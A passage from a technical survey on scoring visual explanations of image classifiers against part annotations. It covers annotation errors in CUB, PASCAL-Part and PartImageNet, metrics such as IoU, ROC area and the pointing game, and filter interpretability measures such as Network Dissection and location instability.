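In the same paper, paid workers on Mechanical Turk and citizen scientists, here unpaid bird enthusiasts, used the same tool to mark the position and visibility of 11 parts. The two groups did equally well, which suggests that marking a part such as the bill takes little knowledge of birds. The paid workers also tended to be faster. When identifying species, however, one skilled volunteer was more accurate than ten paid workers voting together.

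There is no reason to distrust CUB's keypoints just because paid workers made them. They could still be imprecise, because both groups of annotators could make the same mistakes. The 4.4% figure does not estimate how many keypoints are wrong. Wah and colleagues warn that part locations are more prone to error and personal judgement than class labels.

### What later users changed in PASCAL-Part

PASCAL-Part has had no comparable audit, but researchers who reused it have reported problems. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, needed clean part masks to train a classifier. They selected ten classes and found that some parts had many low-quality labels or too few labels. They dropped the parts with many incorrect labels and merged the rest by meaning, which left about four parts per class. They do not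 say how many labels were wrong. Their appendix lists the original labels they kept, so a researcher can check whether a planned test depends on any they dropped.

In *OV-PARTS*, Wei, Yue and colleagues (2023) made a version of Pascal-Part called Pascal-Part-116, which has 116 parts across 17 classes. They merged many labels that differed only in direction, such as left and right, front and back, or upper and lower, because labels like "left front lower leg" were needlessly specific for testing programs that find parts from a written description. The merging does not imply that the original labels were wrong. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that their part data are lower in quality than the usual data for whole objects.

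Earlier simplified versions of Pascal-Part had 58 or 108 parts. Pascal-Part-201, introduced in *FLOAT* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), restores the directional labels and adds small parts such as eyebrows. It also fills gaps in the original annotations, which left large areas of bicycles, motorbikes and televisions without any part label, so the labelled parts of a single object did not connect. *FLOAT* added a "body" to the bicycles and motorbikes and a "frame" to the televisions. Before this change, a heatmap that marked a bicycle's frame matched no part.

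The choice of Pascal-Part version can change a score more than a new explanation method does. The original divides each of a cow's four legs into an upper and a lower section. Suppose the eight sections are equally large and a heatmap marks exactly one of them. Its IoU is 1 with that section but 1/8 with a merged "leg". Merging can also hide errors. If an explanation names the left wing but highlights the right one, it counts as correct under Pascal-Part-116. The merged version suits coarse heatmaps better, but testing an explanation that distinguishes left from right requires the original labels or Pascal-Part-201.

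### Where the head ends

PartImageNet used three stages of quality control for its masks. Annotators took a course and did a trial round before they started. Inspectors then reviewed a random subset of the finished masks and sent back any with obvious errors. If they rejected too much of one person's work, all of it went to someone else. Finally, the examiners, who had written the rules, looked at most of the images.

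Even so, He and colleagues state that no set of rules could make all annotators draw the boundary between head and body in the same place. No visible line separates an animal's head from its neck, and the neck's appearance changes with pose. PartImageNet has no "neck" label for quadrupeds, so annotators have to include the neck in the head or the body. Suppose one annotator draws a dog's head 60 pixels long and another includes 15 more pixels of neck. Neither is wrong, but if the masks are equally high, their IoU is only 60/75, or 0.80.

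To reduce such differences, He and colleagues gave each of the 11 groups of classes to one team, whose members could discuss difficult cases. This makes the masks within a group more consistent, but different teams may still have drawn boundaries differently. If heatmaps score higher on the heads of reptiles than on those of quadrupeds, the cause could be how the teams drew the masks rather than how the classifier works.

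One way to handle an unclear boundary is to exclude a narrow band around it from both the mask and the heatmap before computing the IoU. This works for a large part such as a head but not for a small one such as an eye, because a 5-pixel band inside every edge of a 20-by-20-pixel part removes three quarters of it. *SPIN* avoids some of the problem by not labeling subparts whose boundaries an ordinary person could not place, such as the tip, shaft and base of a tail.

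Other disagreements between heatmaps and part masks come from labeling conventions. PartImageNet counts horns as part of the head, so a heatmap that marks only a ram's horns covers a fraction of the "head" mask and gets a low IoU. When Li and colleagues made PartImageNet++, they re-annotated 68 of PartImageNet's 158 categories and gave the ram a "horn" label. The new dataset allows some masks to overlap and records that the horn belongs to the head. A scoring program has to read those records, or it may treat a pixel on the horn as an error for one of the two parts. Small parts can also cause problems. Li, Wang and colleagues left out PartImageNet's cars because the side mirrors were too tiny to outline usefully.

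In PartImageNet++, one person annotated all 100 images of a category, and inspectors checked ten of them. If the annotations on two or more of those images broke the rules, the annotator had to redo the category. This catches careless work, but a category with 10 incorrectly annotated images would still pass about 74% of the time, and one with 20 about 36%.

### How closely people agree

Such inspections do not measure how similar two people's masks would be. The PartImageNet and PartImageNet++ papers describe their checks in detail but give no IoU between independent annotators. The closest published figures come from other material.

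Annotators agree closely on whole objects with clear edges. In the *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), five people annotated the same 186 images from kitchen videos, and the average IoU between two of them was 0.90. The paper cites a similar figure for the OpenImages dataset and about 0.80 for the hand-drawn outlines in COCO. *Articulate3D* (2024) reports 0.93, but only for a single three-dimensional indoor scene with both objects and parts.

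Annotators agree more closely on some body parts than on others. *ChildGaze* (2026) compares boxes that two annotators drew around faces and hands. The mean IoU was about 0.89 for faces, 0.84 to 0.87 for adults' hands, and only 0.66 to 0.69 for children's hands. An average over all parts, here 0.81, does not show that range.

Unclear edges also lower agreement between annotators. For *RipBench* (2026), a dataset of rip currents, two experts each annotated 200 of the other's images without seeing the existing labels. Of the 600 pairs of masks, 97.5% had an IoU of at least 0.5, but only 57.3% reached 0.75. A program that copied one expert perfectly would therefore fail the stricter threshold on about 43% of the other expert's masks. A rip current has a vaguer edge than a dog's head, so these figures probably do not apply to object parts. Agreement on parts may well also drop at the higher threshold,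 though, which is a reason to be careful with strict thresholds.

### Estimating the ceiling

It is better to measure agreement on the images in the test than to borrow a figure. The ceiling is roughly the score that one careful person's masks get when another person's serve as the reference. A researcher can estimate it in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the test images, for example 100. At the five minutes per image that PartImageNet++ took, annotating them again takes a little over eight hours.
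2. Give a new annotator the dataset's original rules but not its masks. Someone who can see the old outline will tend to follow it.
3. Compute the IoU between the old and new masks for each part. With more than two annotators, compute it for every pair on the same image, as *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) does.
4. Count separately the parts that only one person marked.
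5. Report the median IoU for each part, and the share of pairs above any threshold that the test uses.

The fourth step matters because an IoU between annotators usually covers only the objects that both of them marked. The IoU of 0.90 in the *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* comes from the 940 objects that all five people annotated. For another 187 of the 1,422 listed objects (13%), some annotators drew a mask and others did not.

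CUB may not need new annotation, because Wah and colleagues released the individual workers' annotations for the training images. The distance from each worker's click to the median of the other four workers' clicks directly measures human error.

The ceiling set by human agreement is approximate, and an explanation can score somewhat above it without anything being wrong. Suppose one annotator places a 20-pixel-wide part 2.5 pixels too far left and another places it 2.5 pixels too far right. Their masks have an IoU of 15/25, or 0.60, but a correctly placed mask would have an IoU of 17.5/22.5, or 0.78, with either of them. When two methods both score near or above human agreement, the annotations are a poor basis for ranking them.

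Heatmaps often score far below the maximum that annotation errors allow, especially on parts smaller than one cell of the heatmap's grid. When they do, the coarseness of the heatmap may limit the score more than the annotation errors.

Scoring two methods against both the old masks and the new ones shows whether the difference between them depends on the annotator. For example, if method A scores 0.62 and method B 0.58 with the old masks, but A scores 0.59 and B 0.60 with the new ones, A's lead has gone from +0.04 to −0.01. Changing the annotator moved the lead by 0.05, more than its original size. This test is better than comparing the lead with the ceiling, because an annotation error often affects both methods equally and cancels out. If A leads by 0.04 with both sets of masks, annotation error is an unlikely explanation, even if the two annotators agree only moderately. A confidence interval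 is still needed to check whether the sample is large enough to rule out chance.

### Absent, hidden and unlabelled parts

Before scoring, researchers need to decide how to handle images that have no mask for a part. If a missing mask is treated as empty, the IoU is 0 when the heatmap marks anything and undefined (0/0) when it marks nothing. Software may handle these cases without warning the user, so two programs can report different averages for the same heatmaps.

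Some objects lack the annotated part, as with snakes, which have no feet, and many sheep, which have no horns. Singh and colleagues compute the IoU for a part only over images that contain it, which is reasonable for measuring overlap but ignores false alarms. A supposed "horn filter" could respond to every hornless sheep without lowering its score. Reports should therefore also include the share of images without the part that still trigger a strong response from the filter.

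A part can also be present but hidden, and CUB's visibility annotations make these cases easy to exclude. When an object covers only some of a part, PartImageNet's rules exclude that object from the part's mask. A twig in front of a wing therefore leaves a gap in the mask, and a heatmap that marks the whole wing loses a little IoU. A heatmap on a 32-pixel grid can't avoid this loss, so filling narrow gaps before scoring is fairer, provided the same rule applies to every method.

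The worst case is a visible part that nobody labelled, because the blank area then looks the same as background. In ADE20K, only the validation images have complete part annotations. A chair in a training image may have four visible legs but no "leg" mask, so the missing label should count as unknown rather than absent. The same applies to bicycle frames, which the original PASCAL-Part does not label. To keep the original labels, a researcher can subtract all the part masks from the mask of the whole bicycle and report how much of the heatmap falls on the remainder. If much of it does, the method may have found a real part that the dataset does not name.

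## Scoring a heatmap against part regions

Researchers compare heatmaps with part masks using several different scores, which can disagree about which of two heatmaps is better.

### Four scores for two heatmaps

In this example, a 4 by 4 grid divides a photograph into cells, and a bird's head fills the four cells in bold. Columns A1 to A4 show one heatmap, and columns B1 to B4 show another.

| A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
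|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | **0.1** | 0.2 | 0 | **0.8** | **0.8** | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| **0.1** | **0.1** | 0.2 | 0 | **0.8** | **0.8** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

1. The pointing game checks whether the highest value lies on the part. It does in A, but in B it lies one cell to the right of the head. Over many images, the score is the percentage of hits.
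2. The share of heatmap mass is the sum of the values on the part divided by the sum of all values. For A this is 1.3/2.5, or 0.52, and for B it is 3.2/8.6, or 0.37.
3. IoU needs a threshold. At 0.5, A marks one cell, which is on the head, so its IoU is 1/4. B marks five cells, four of them on the head, so its IoU is 4/5. Some studies report F1 instead, which is 2PR/(P + R), where the precision P is the share of marked cells that lie on the part and the recall R is the share of the part that is marked. On a single image, F1 always ranks heatmaps in the same order as IoU.
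4. The area under the ROC curve needs no threshold. Pair every cell on the part with every cell off it, and count how often the cell on the part has the higher value, with a tie counting as half. There are 4 × 12 = 48 pairs. A wins 30 of them and B wins 44.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
| Share of mass on the head | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| IoU at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
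| F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| ROC area | 0.63 | 0.92 |

A is better on the first two scores and B on the others. The pointing game scores only the location of the heatmap's peak. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that three methods hit the right object in 37.7% to 39.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for always pointing at the centre of the image.

The share of mass is higher for a heatmap that is close to zero away from the part. B scores poorly because it has a uniform background of 0.4. Many programs first apply min–max normalisation, which subtracts the lowest value and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. This leaves A unchanged but raises B's share to 0.73, which is higher than A's.

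IoU and F1 are high when a heatmap marks the whole part and little else, while ROC area is high when the part's pixels score above the others. ROC area can be misleadingly high for a small part. Suppose a bird fills 20% of a photograph, its head fills 1%, and a heatmap marks the whole bird evenly. The ROC area for the head is 0.90, although the heatmap does not distinguish the head from the tail. The share of the heatmap's mass on the head is only 0.05. Computing the ROC area over the bird's pixels alone gives 0.5, the same as random guessing.

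Another score that needs no threshold is the average absolute difference between the heatmap and the mask. It works poorly for small parts, because a blank heatmap matches the mask at every pixel outside the part. In the example, the average error is 0.24 for A, 0.39 for B and only 0.25 for a blank heatmap.

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, used this error to score Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. They compared an ordinary object mask with a graded one, built from the regions that ten people each marked as most representative of the object. For animals, people tended to mark the face. Scores based on the graded mask correlated better with other people's ratings of the heatmaps (0.43, against 0.27 for the ordinary mask). The graded mask therefore seems to be a better measure of plausibility, but it is no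 better as a measure of faithfulness.

All of these scores also require someone to choose the part. A heatmap for "sparrow" explains a prediction that may not depend on the head, so a low score for the head is not necessarily an error. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) addresses this by using pairs of CUB species for which the location of the correct cue is known.

### ROC area and the accuracy of the network

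In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues tested whether more accurate networks produce heatmaps with a larger area under the ROC curve. They trained seven networks on CUB-200-2011 and made heatmaps with four methods. They scored the heatmaps against the box around the whole bird rather than its parts, but the same calculation works with a part mask. They repeated the experiment on 534 photographs, using experts' outlines of kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer that appears in some of them.

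Average ROC areas on CUB ranged from 0.51 to 0.71. Across the seven networks, the correlation between ROC area and accuracy was 0.52 to 0.75 on CUB and 0.67 to 0.79 on the trees, depending on the heatmap method. Jia and colleagues call this a strong relationship, but with only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only one of the eight correlations does.

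The CUB result also depends heavily on AlexNet, an old network that classified only 49.5% of the test images correctly and had the lowest ROC area with every method. Without AlexNet, the correlations calculated from the published figures range from −0.52 to 0.15, so the other six networks provide no evidence that more accurate networks have better-placed heatmaps.

Jia and colleagues also scored each network after each of 50 training rounds. Accuracy and ROC area rose together, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.97 on CUB. But anything that improves during training will correlate with accuracy.

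Another experiment used the scores to choose among versions of a network with few validation images. For six of the seven networks, selecting by the best mixture of accuracy and ROC area gave versions that were 0.25 to 0.9 percentage points more accurate on the tree test set than selecting by accuracy alone. The best mixture is known only from the test results, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

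### A score for every part

*Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps* (Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues, 2024) introduces PQAH, a method for measuring which parts a heatmap covers. PQAH applies min–max normalisation to the heatmap, marks every pixel above 0.5 and computes an F1 score for each part. Recall is the share of the part's pixels that are marked. Precision is calculated over the whole object, because a heatmap for "bird" isn't expected to mark only the head.

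Suppose a heatmap marks 1,000 pixels, 800 of them on the bird. Precision is then 0.8 for every part. If the heatmap covers all 200 pixels of the head, the head scores 0.89. If it covers 10 of the tail's 100 pixels, the tail scores 0.18. PQAH also scores the background, by comparing the unmarked pixels with the pixels outside the object.

Because all parts share the same precision, a heatmap that marks exactly the whole bird scores 1 for every part. A high score for the head therefore does not show that the heatmap singles out the head, and PQAH is better understood as a measure of coverage. In the example, the head's ordinary IoU is only 200/1,000, or 0.20.

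Tursun and colleagues tested four networks on PartImageNet's 4,598 test images with Grad-CAM and SESS, an add-on that combines heatmaps from several scaled and shifted views of the image. The median part score was 0.63 for the larger of two vision transformers, 0.61 for ResNet-50, 0.50 for the smaller transformer and 0.39 for VGG-16. The networks rank in the same order by ImageNet accuracy. But the study tested only four networks, and like other standard ImageNet classifiers, they had probably trained on most of these photographs.

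The heatmap method mattered as much as the network. *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps* reports medians of 0.63 for Score-CAM, 0.61 for Grad-CAM, 0.52 for RISE and 0.37 for Guided Backpropagation, apparently all for ResNet-50. If so, a score cannot be attributed to the classifier alone. The averages also hide differences between parts and classes. For example, RISE came third overall but scored highest on aeroplanes.

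In an appendix, Tursun and colleagues used part scores without needing to know which part the network should rely on. They divided each lung in chest X-rays into three "parts" and scored a network that detects COVID-19. The heatmaps highlighted the left lung more for COVID-19 and the right lung more often for viral pneumonia. Retraining the network on images with random patches blanked out reduced this difference.

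### Matching each heatmap to a part

According to *FICNN* (2023), most methods for interpreting what a network has learned used to be presented with only a few example pictures, which made them hard to compare. *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023) proposed a common test and used it to compare VEBI, which selects the filters relevant to each class; ProtoPNet, the prototype network from *This Looks Like That*; and a method that finds recurring "topics" in the activations. Each method produced heatmaps for three network designs, trained on either CUB-70, a dataset of 70 bird species, or CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with masks for parts such as the nose, lips and hair.

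The protocol turns each heatmap into a region, computes the region's IoU with every annotated part and labels the heatmap with the part that has the highest IoU, so nobody has to choose a part in advance. For each part, it then computes a method's weighted average IoU. It adds up the IoUs of the method's heatmaps that pass a minimum and divides by the number of passing heatmaps from all methods.

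Suppose one method has 40 passing heatmaps for the bill with an average IoU of 0.5, and another has 10 with an average of 0.7. Their scores are 20/50 = 0.40 and 7/50 = 0.14, so the metric rewards finding the bill often more than outlining it well. Adding a third method with 50 passing heatmaps halves the first two scores. Scores are therefore not comparable between papers that use different sets of methods.

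VEBI did best for four of the six combinations of network and dataset. In Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas's supplement, the heatmaps with the highest IoU marked whole birds or their parts, while those with the lowest marked foliage. The network may really have used the background, as with the Waterbirds heatmaps.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to control how much information each patch receives from the others. Many of its heatmaps come from these weights. Attention rollout, for example, combines the weights of all layers, and a gradient-weighted version accounts for the predicted class.

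In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) trained some transformers only to classify birds and others first to write captions and then to classify, and scored their heatmaps on CUB. To score parts, they drew a circle around each keypoint and divided the average heatmap value inside the circles by the average on the rest of the bird. They also measured the share of heatmap mass on the background.

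| Heatmap method | Training | Circles ÷ rest of bird | Mass on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted | classification only | 1.13 | 69% |
| Gradient-weighted | captions first | 1.22 | 61% |
| Attention rollout | classification only | 1.10 | 61% |
| Attention rollout | captions first | 1.11 | 56% |

The caption-trained networks had better-placed heatmaps with both methods but were slightly less accurate (84.7% against 85.7%), which is another reason to doubt that location scores track accuracy. In every network's heatmaps, more than half of the mass was on the background, and the regions around the keypoints received at most 22% more than the rest of the bird. With a larger transformer, the differences were in the same direction but mostly smaller.

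*Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (Chen, Tan and Shen, 2026) used PartImageNet's masks to test vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Its heatmaps show where a model attends for a word such as "neck". For the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a different method scored best on each metric. A version of the paper's own method had the largest share of mass on the part (8.4%), the earlier method TAM had the highest IoU (10.5%), and CP-LRP had the shortest distance from a peak to the part. The distance metric uses the closest of up to five peaks, so a heatmap with scattered peaks has more chances of having one near the part.

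The paper reports the part's share of the heatmap's total mass in one column and its share of the mass on the object in another. The second share should never be smaller than the first, because the object contains the part and the object's mass can't exceed the total, but in many rows it is. The two columns probably come from differently processed heatmaps, so it is safer to compare methods within a column than to compare the two columns with each other.

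### Thresholds, enlargement and negative values

Changing the threshold can reverse a ranking. In the grid example, B has the higher IoU at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.1, B scores 0.25 because it marks the entire image, while A scores 0.40. In an example from Jia and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 increased a heatmap's precision from 0.29 to 0.66 but reduced its recall from 0.48 to 0.11.

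Even when the threshold is set automatically, the ranking of methods can depend on how it is set. Chen and colleagues tried two automatic thresholds on the vision-language heatmaps, the heatmap's own mean and Otsu's method, which splits the values into two groups that are each as uniform as possible. For the model Qwen2-VL-7B, TAM scored higher than CP-LRP with Otsu's method (7.1% against 6.6%) but lower with the mean (7.3% against 8.2%). Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas gave each method the threshold that maximised its coverage. This is fairer than using one arbitrary value, but the threshold should be chosen on separate images, or the score will be too favourable. Reporting IoU over a range of thresholds avoids having to choose one.

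The method used to enlarge a coarse heatmap also affects its score. Suppose one cell of a 7-by-7 heatmap is 1, all the others are 0, and the part fills exactly that cell, which covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image. If the software copies each cell's value to all its pixels, the IoU at a threshold of 0.5 is 1, and so is the share of heatmap mass on the part. With bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly, the area above the threshold shrinks and the IoU falls to about 0.61. The share of mass on the part falls to 0.56. Every method in a comparison should therefore use the same enlargement method.

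Some methods give negative values to pixels that count against the class. Suppose the values add up to 6 on the head, 2 on the rest of the bird and −4 on the water. Setting negative values to zero puts 6/8 of the mass on the head, while using absolute values puts 6/12 there. Dividing by the plain sum gives 6/4, which is meaningless as a share. Zeroing is appropriate for measuring what supports the predicted class, and absolute values are appropriate for measuring what affects the score in either direction. Min–max normalisation is a poor choice here because it gives positive mass to pixels that had no effect.

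### Turning keypoints into regions

When scoring against keypoints, the researcher has to decide how close the heatmap's peak must be to the keypoint to count as a hit. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) counts a hit on CUB if the peak lies within one patch of the keypoint. With 16-pixel patches, this accepts a square 48 pixels wide, which on a small bird could contain the eye, the bill and the forehead. The paper also averages the left and right keypoints for eyes, legs and wings. If both wings are visible, the average can lie on the bird's back, and a peak in the middle of either wing may count as a miss. Accepting a peak near either wing would avoid this.

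A region that grows with the bird is fairer than one of fixed size, but how fair it is depends on how it grows. Kibria and Lafond make the radius of their circles proportional to the bird's area, so a bird with four times the area gets circles with 16 times the area, which cover four times as large a fraction of the bird. Making the radius proportional to the square root of the bird's area would keep that fraction constant. They report that the advantage of caption training holds for several circle sizes, and any study that builds regions from keypoints should also test several sizes.

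Simplifying the shape of masks causes similar problems. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 heatmap methods on eight networks. For the pointing game, it replaces each object's mask with the smallest box around the object, so a peak on the grass between a horse's legs counts as a hit.

### Misclassified images

If a network mistakes a sparrow for a finch, a heatmap can show the evidence for either species. *Does Explainability Transfer?* uses heatmaps for the predicted class, in this case the finch, which is the right choice for finding out why the network made its prediction. A heatmap for the correct class would show the evidence for a sparrow instead, so researchers should report which class they use.

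Including misclassified images can also make explanation scores depend on accuracy. Suppose every network has an average ROC area of 0.70 on images it classifies correctly and 0.55 on the others. A network with 50% accuracy then averages 0.625 and one with 76% accuracy averages 0.664, although the two score the same within each group. Jia and colleagues averaged over all test images, so this could explain part of AlexNet's low score. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether it does. To compare networks, a researcher can use only the images that all of them classify correctly, though this leaves out the hardest images.

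## Scoring whether a filter represents one part

A test of whether a filter represents a bird's head has to check that the filter responds to the head across images, whereas researchers score a heatmap one image at a time because it explains a single prediction. For filters, researchers mostly use two metrics. Part interpretability is the share of images in which the filter's region overlaps a part's mask well enough. Location instability is how much the distance from the filter's peak to fixed keypoints varies across images.

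### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the method on which part interpretability builds. They treat each filter as if it were a program for outlining one concept, and look for the concept it outlines best. The candidates are the labels of the Broden collection, which include 234 kinds of part. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on every image and record the filter's feature maps.
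2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the filter's values exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation and mark the pixels at or above the threshold.
4. Compute one IoU per concept for the whole dataset.
5. Give the filter the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

If M(x) is the filter's marked region in image x and L(x) is the mask of a concept, the IoU in step 4 is

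Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where both sums run over the images. For a part, the sums include every image that has any part label. A filter that responds to wheels as well as heads therefore loses score on the photographs of cars.

A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks because step 2 limits how high the IoU can go. The filter marks only about 0.5% of all pixels. If heads cover 5% of the pixels, a filter that marks only heads has an IoU of at most 0.5/5, or 0.10. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many filters get a label but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

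The score also depends on the dataset's labels. Broden merges left with right and uses one label for the same part of different animals, so "left front cat leg" becomes "leg". A filter that responds only to cats' legs therefore misses most of the legs in the dataset and gets a low IoU. Bau and colleagues warn that a filter also scores badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks.

Human raters checked the labels given to filters in a version of AlexNet that recognises scenes. For each filter, they saw 15 images with its strongest regions highlighted, and voted on whether the label described most of those regions. For the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives separate figures for parts, 75% for automatic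 labels and 88% for human ones, but only 16 filters in that layer were part detectors.

To test whether individual filters match concepts better than mixtures of filters do, Bau and colleagues replaced the layer's 256 filters with 256 random mixtures of them. They used a rotation, which later layers can undo, so the network can still make exactly the same predictions. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original filters, so a filter's match with a concept depends on more than the information in the layer as a whole. Zhou and colleagues report that one mixture's strongest images looked like those of a consistent head detector, but its IoU over the whole dataset showed that it was less consistent than those images suggested.

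### Counting images instead of pixels

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and colleagues kept the 0.5% threshold but changed the later steps. They draw a circle around each position that passes the threshold to approximate its receptive field. The circles in an image together form the filter's region. They compute a separate IoU for each part in each image, and the filter matches the part if the IoU exceeds 0.2.

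For each part, the metric takes the images that contain the part and computes the share in which the filter matches it. The filter's part interpretability is the highest of these shares, and the network's score is the average over its filters.

Suppose a test uses 100 photographs of birds. All show the head and torso, but only 60 show the tail. A filter matches the head in 77 photographs, the torso in 40 and the tail in 12. Dividing each count by the number of photographs that show the part gives 0.77, 0.40 and 0.20, and the filter's score is the highest of these, 0.77. A rarely visible part can distort the score. If only five photographs show the legs and the filter matches them in four, its score rises to 0.80. Taking the highest of several shares also raises scores by chance, so the metric needs a baseline.

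Pooling pixels and counting images can give very different results. Suppose a filter exactly marks a 10,000-pixel head in one close-up but misses a 400-pixel head in each of nine other photographs. The pooled IoU is 10,000/13,600, or 0.74, because the close-up contains most of the head pixels, but the share of images where the filter finds the head is only 1/10. The reverse can happen when a filter marks the head in every photograph of a bird but also marks wheels in photographs of cars. The wheels lower the pooled IoU but don't affect the share of images, which is calculated only from photographs of the target animal.

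| | *Network Dissection* | *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's region | enlarged feature map at or above the threshold | circles around the positions above the threshold |
| IoU | one per part, pooled over the dataset | one per part in each image |
| Cut-off | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Images that count | all images with any part label | images of the target animal that contain the part |
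| Part labels | 234, shared between kinds of object | four or five per animal |
| Result | the name of a concept, or none | share of images matched, for the best part |

Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.2 because they thought parts needed a stricter criterion than colours and textures. Their test is not five times as strict as the one in *Network Dissection*, because drawing circles can make the filter's region much larger than 0.5% of the pixels, which removes the limit that keeps IoU low in the earlier test.

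### Eyes fail and heads pass

Zhang and colleagues scored filters on PASCAL-Part with a shortened list of parts. For birds, the head includes the beak and eyes, the torso includes the neck and wings, and the other parts are the legs and the tail. The parts for cats and dogs are the head, torso, front legs, back legs and tail. The list for cows, horses and sheep is the same but leaves out the tail. Merging labels is a common way to clean data, but here it also makes the test easier to pass.

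When a filter's region contains a part completely, their IoU is the part's area divided by the region's. The part must therefore fill more than a fifth of the region for the filter to match it, however precisely the region is centred on the part. Suppose the region covers 20% of a photograph and contains the whole head, including an eye. The eye covers 2% of the photograph, so its IoU is 2/20, or 0.10, and the filter does not match it. The merged head covers 15%, so its IoU is 15/20, or 0.75, and the filter matches it.

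The size of the circles matters just as much. Halving the radius reduces the region to 5% of the photograph. If the region still contains the eye and stays inside the head, its IoU is 2/5 = 0.40 with the eye and 5/15 = 0.33 with the head, so the filter now matches both. A very large region can also match a part without singling it out. If the torso fills 40% of a tightly cropped image, a region covering the entire image matches the torso with an IoU of 0.40.

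The merged list also hides some differences that the metric should detect. A filter that responds to the eye in half of the photographs and to the beak in the other half can match the head in all of them. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a longer journal version of the study, includes part names that people gave to the filters of networks trained on single animals. For cats, 55.8% of the filters represented the eyes and 32.7% the nose and mouth. The metric cannot distinguish these two groups because PASCAL-Part's labels for both areas are merged into the head.

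In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two limits of part interpretability. Training does not tie a filter to a named part, so a filter may consistently represent the head together with the neck, or the area where the torso meets the tail. A strict comparison with the mask of either part would penalise such a filter, which is why they describe the thresholds of 0.04 and 0.2 as relatively loose. They also say that existing methods can only approximate the size of the image region behind an activation, so the IoU is approximate too.

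### Location instability

The second metric uses distances instead of regions, measuring how far a filter's peak is from other parts of the object. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (2017) introduced it on the assumption that these distances should stay roughly the same if the filter always responds to the same part. A filter for a dog's shoulder, for example, should peak at a similar distance from the head in every photograph.

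Let p be the position of the filter's highest activation in an image, projected to the centre of its receptive field, and let q_k be the position of keypoint k. For an image w pixels wide and h pixels high, the normalised distance is

d_k = ‖p − q_k‖ / √(w² + h²).

The denominator is the image's diagonal, so the distance does not depend on the resolution. The filter's deviation for keypoint k is the standard deviation of d_k across images,

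D_k = √(var(d_k)).

A filter's location instability is the average of D_k over the keypoints, and a layer's is the average over its filters. Lower values are better. In a square image 224 pixels wide, the diagonal is about 317 pixels, so an instability of 0.10 means that the distance typically varies by about 32 pixels.

The metric measures only how much the distance between a filter's peak and a part varies across images. A filter whose peak is always 100 pixels from the head has a deviation of zero for the head, even if no annotator has named the place where it peaks. Zhang and colleagues list this as an advantage, because a filter that represents half a head can still score well. They also consider the metric more robust than part interpretability, since calculating it requires the centre of a receptive field but not its size.

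Some keypoints are missing from some images. For each filter and keypoint, Zhang and colleagues therefore use only images that contain the keypoint, and of those only the 100 in which the filter's peak is highest. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* used the top 20. This selection can make a filter look better than it is, as with the mixture that looked like a head detector. A filter that responds to heads in its 100 strongest images and to grass in all the others can still have a low instability. Repeating the calculation on a random sample of images would reveal this problem.

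Zhang and colleagues chose the keypoints that appeared most often in the test images:

| Dataset | Keypoints |
|---|---|
| ILSVRC 2013 DET Animal-Part | head, front legs |
| PASCAL-Part | head, neck, torso |
| CUB-200-2011 | head, back, tail |

For datasets with masks or boxes, the keypoint is the centre of the part. Because the choice of keypoint differs between datasets, a score on one is not comparable with a score on another.

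### Two parts at the same distance

A filter that alternates between two parts can have a low instability if both are equally far from the keypoint. Suppose that in every photograph, a bird's head is 80 pixels to the left of its back and its tail is 80 pixels to the right. A filter peaks on the head in half of the photographs and on the tail in the rest. The peak is always 80 pixels from the back, so the filter's deviation for the back is zero, the same as for a filter that always peaks on the head.

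The problem shows up in the other keypoints. The distance from the head is 0 pixels in half of the photographs and 160 in the others, so its standard deviation is 80 pixels, or 0.25 after normalisation. The tail gives the same result. The average over the three keypoints is 0.17, which is a poor score.

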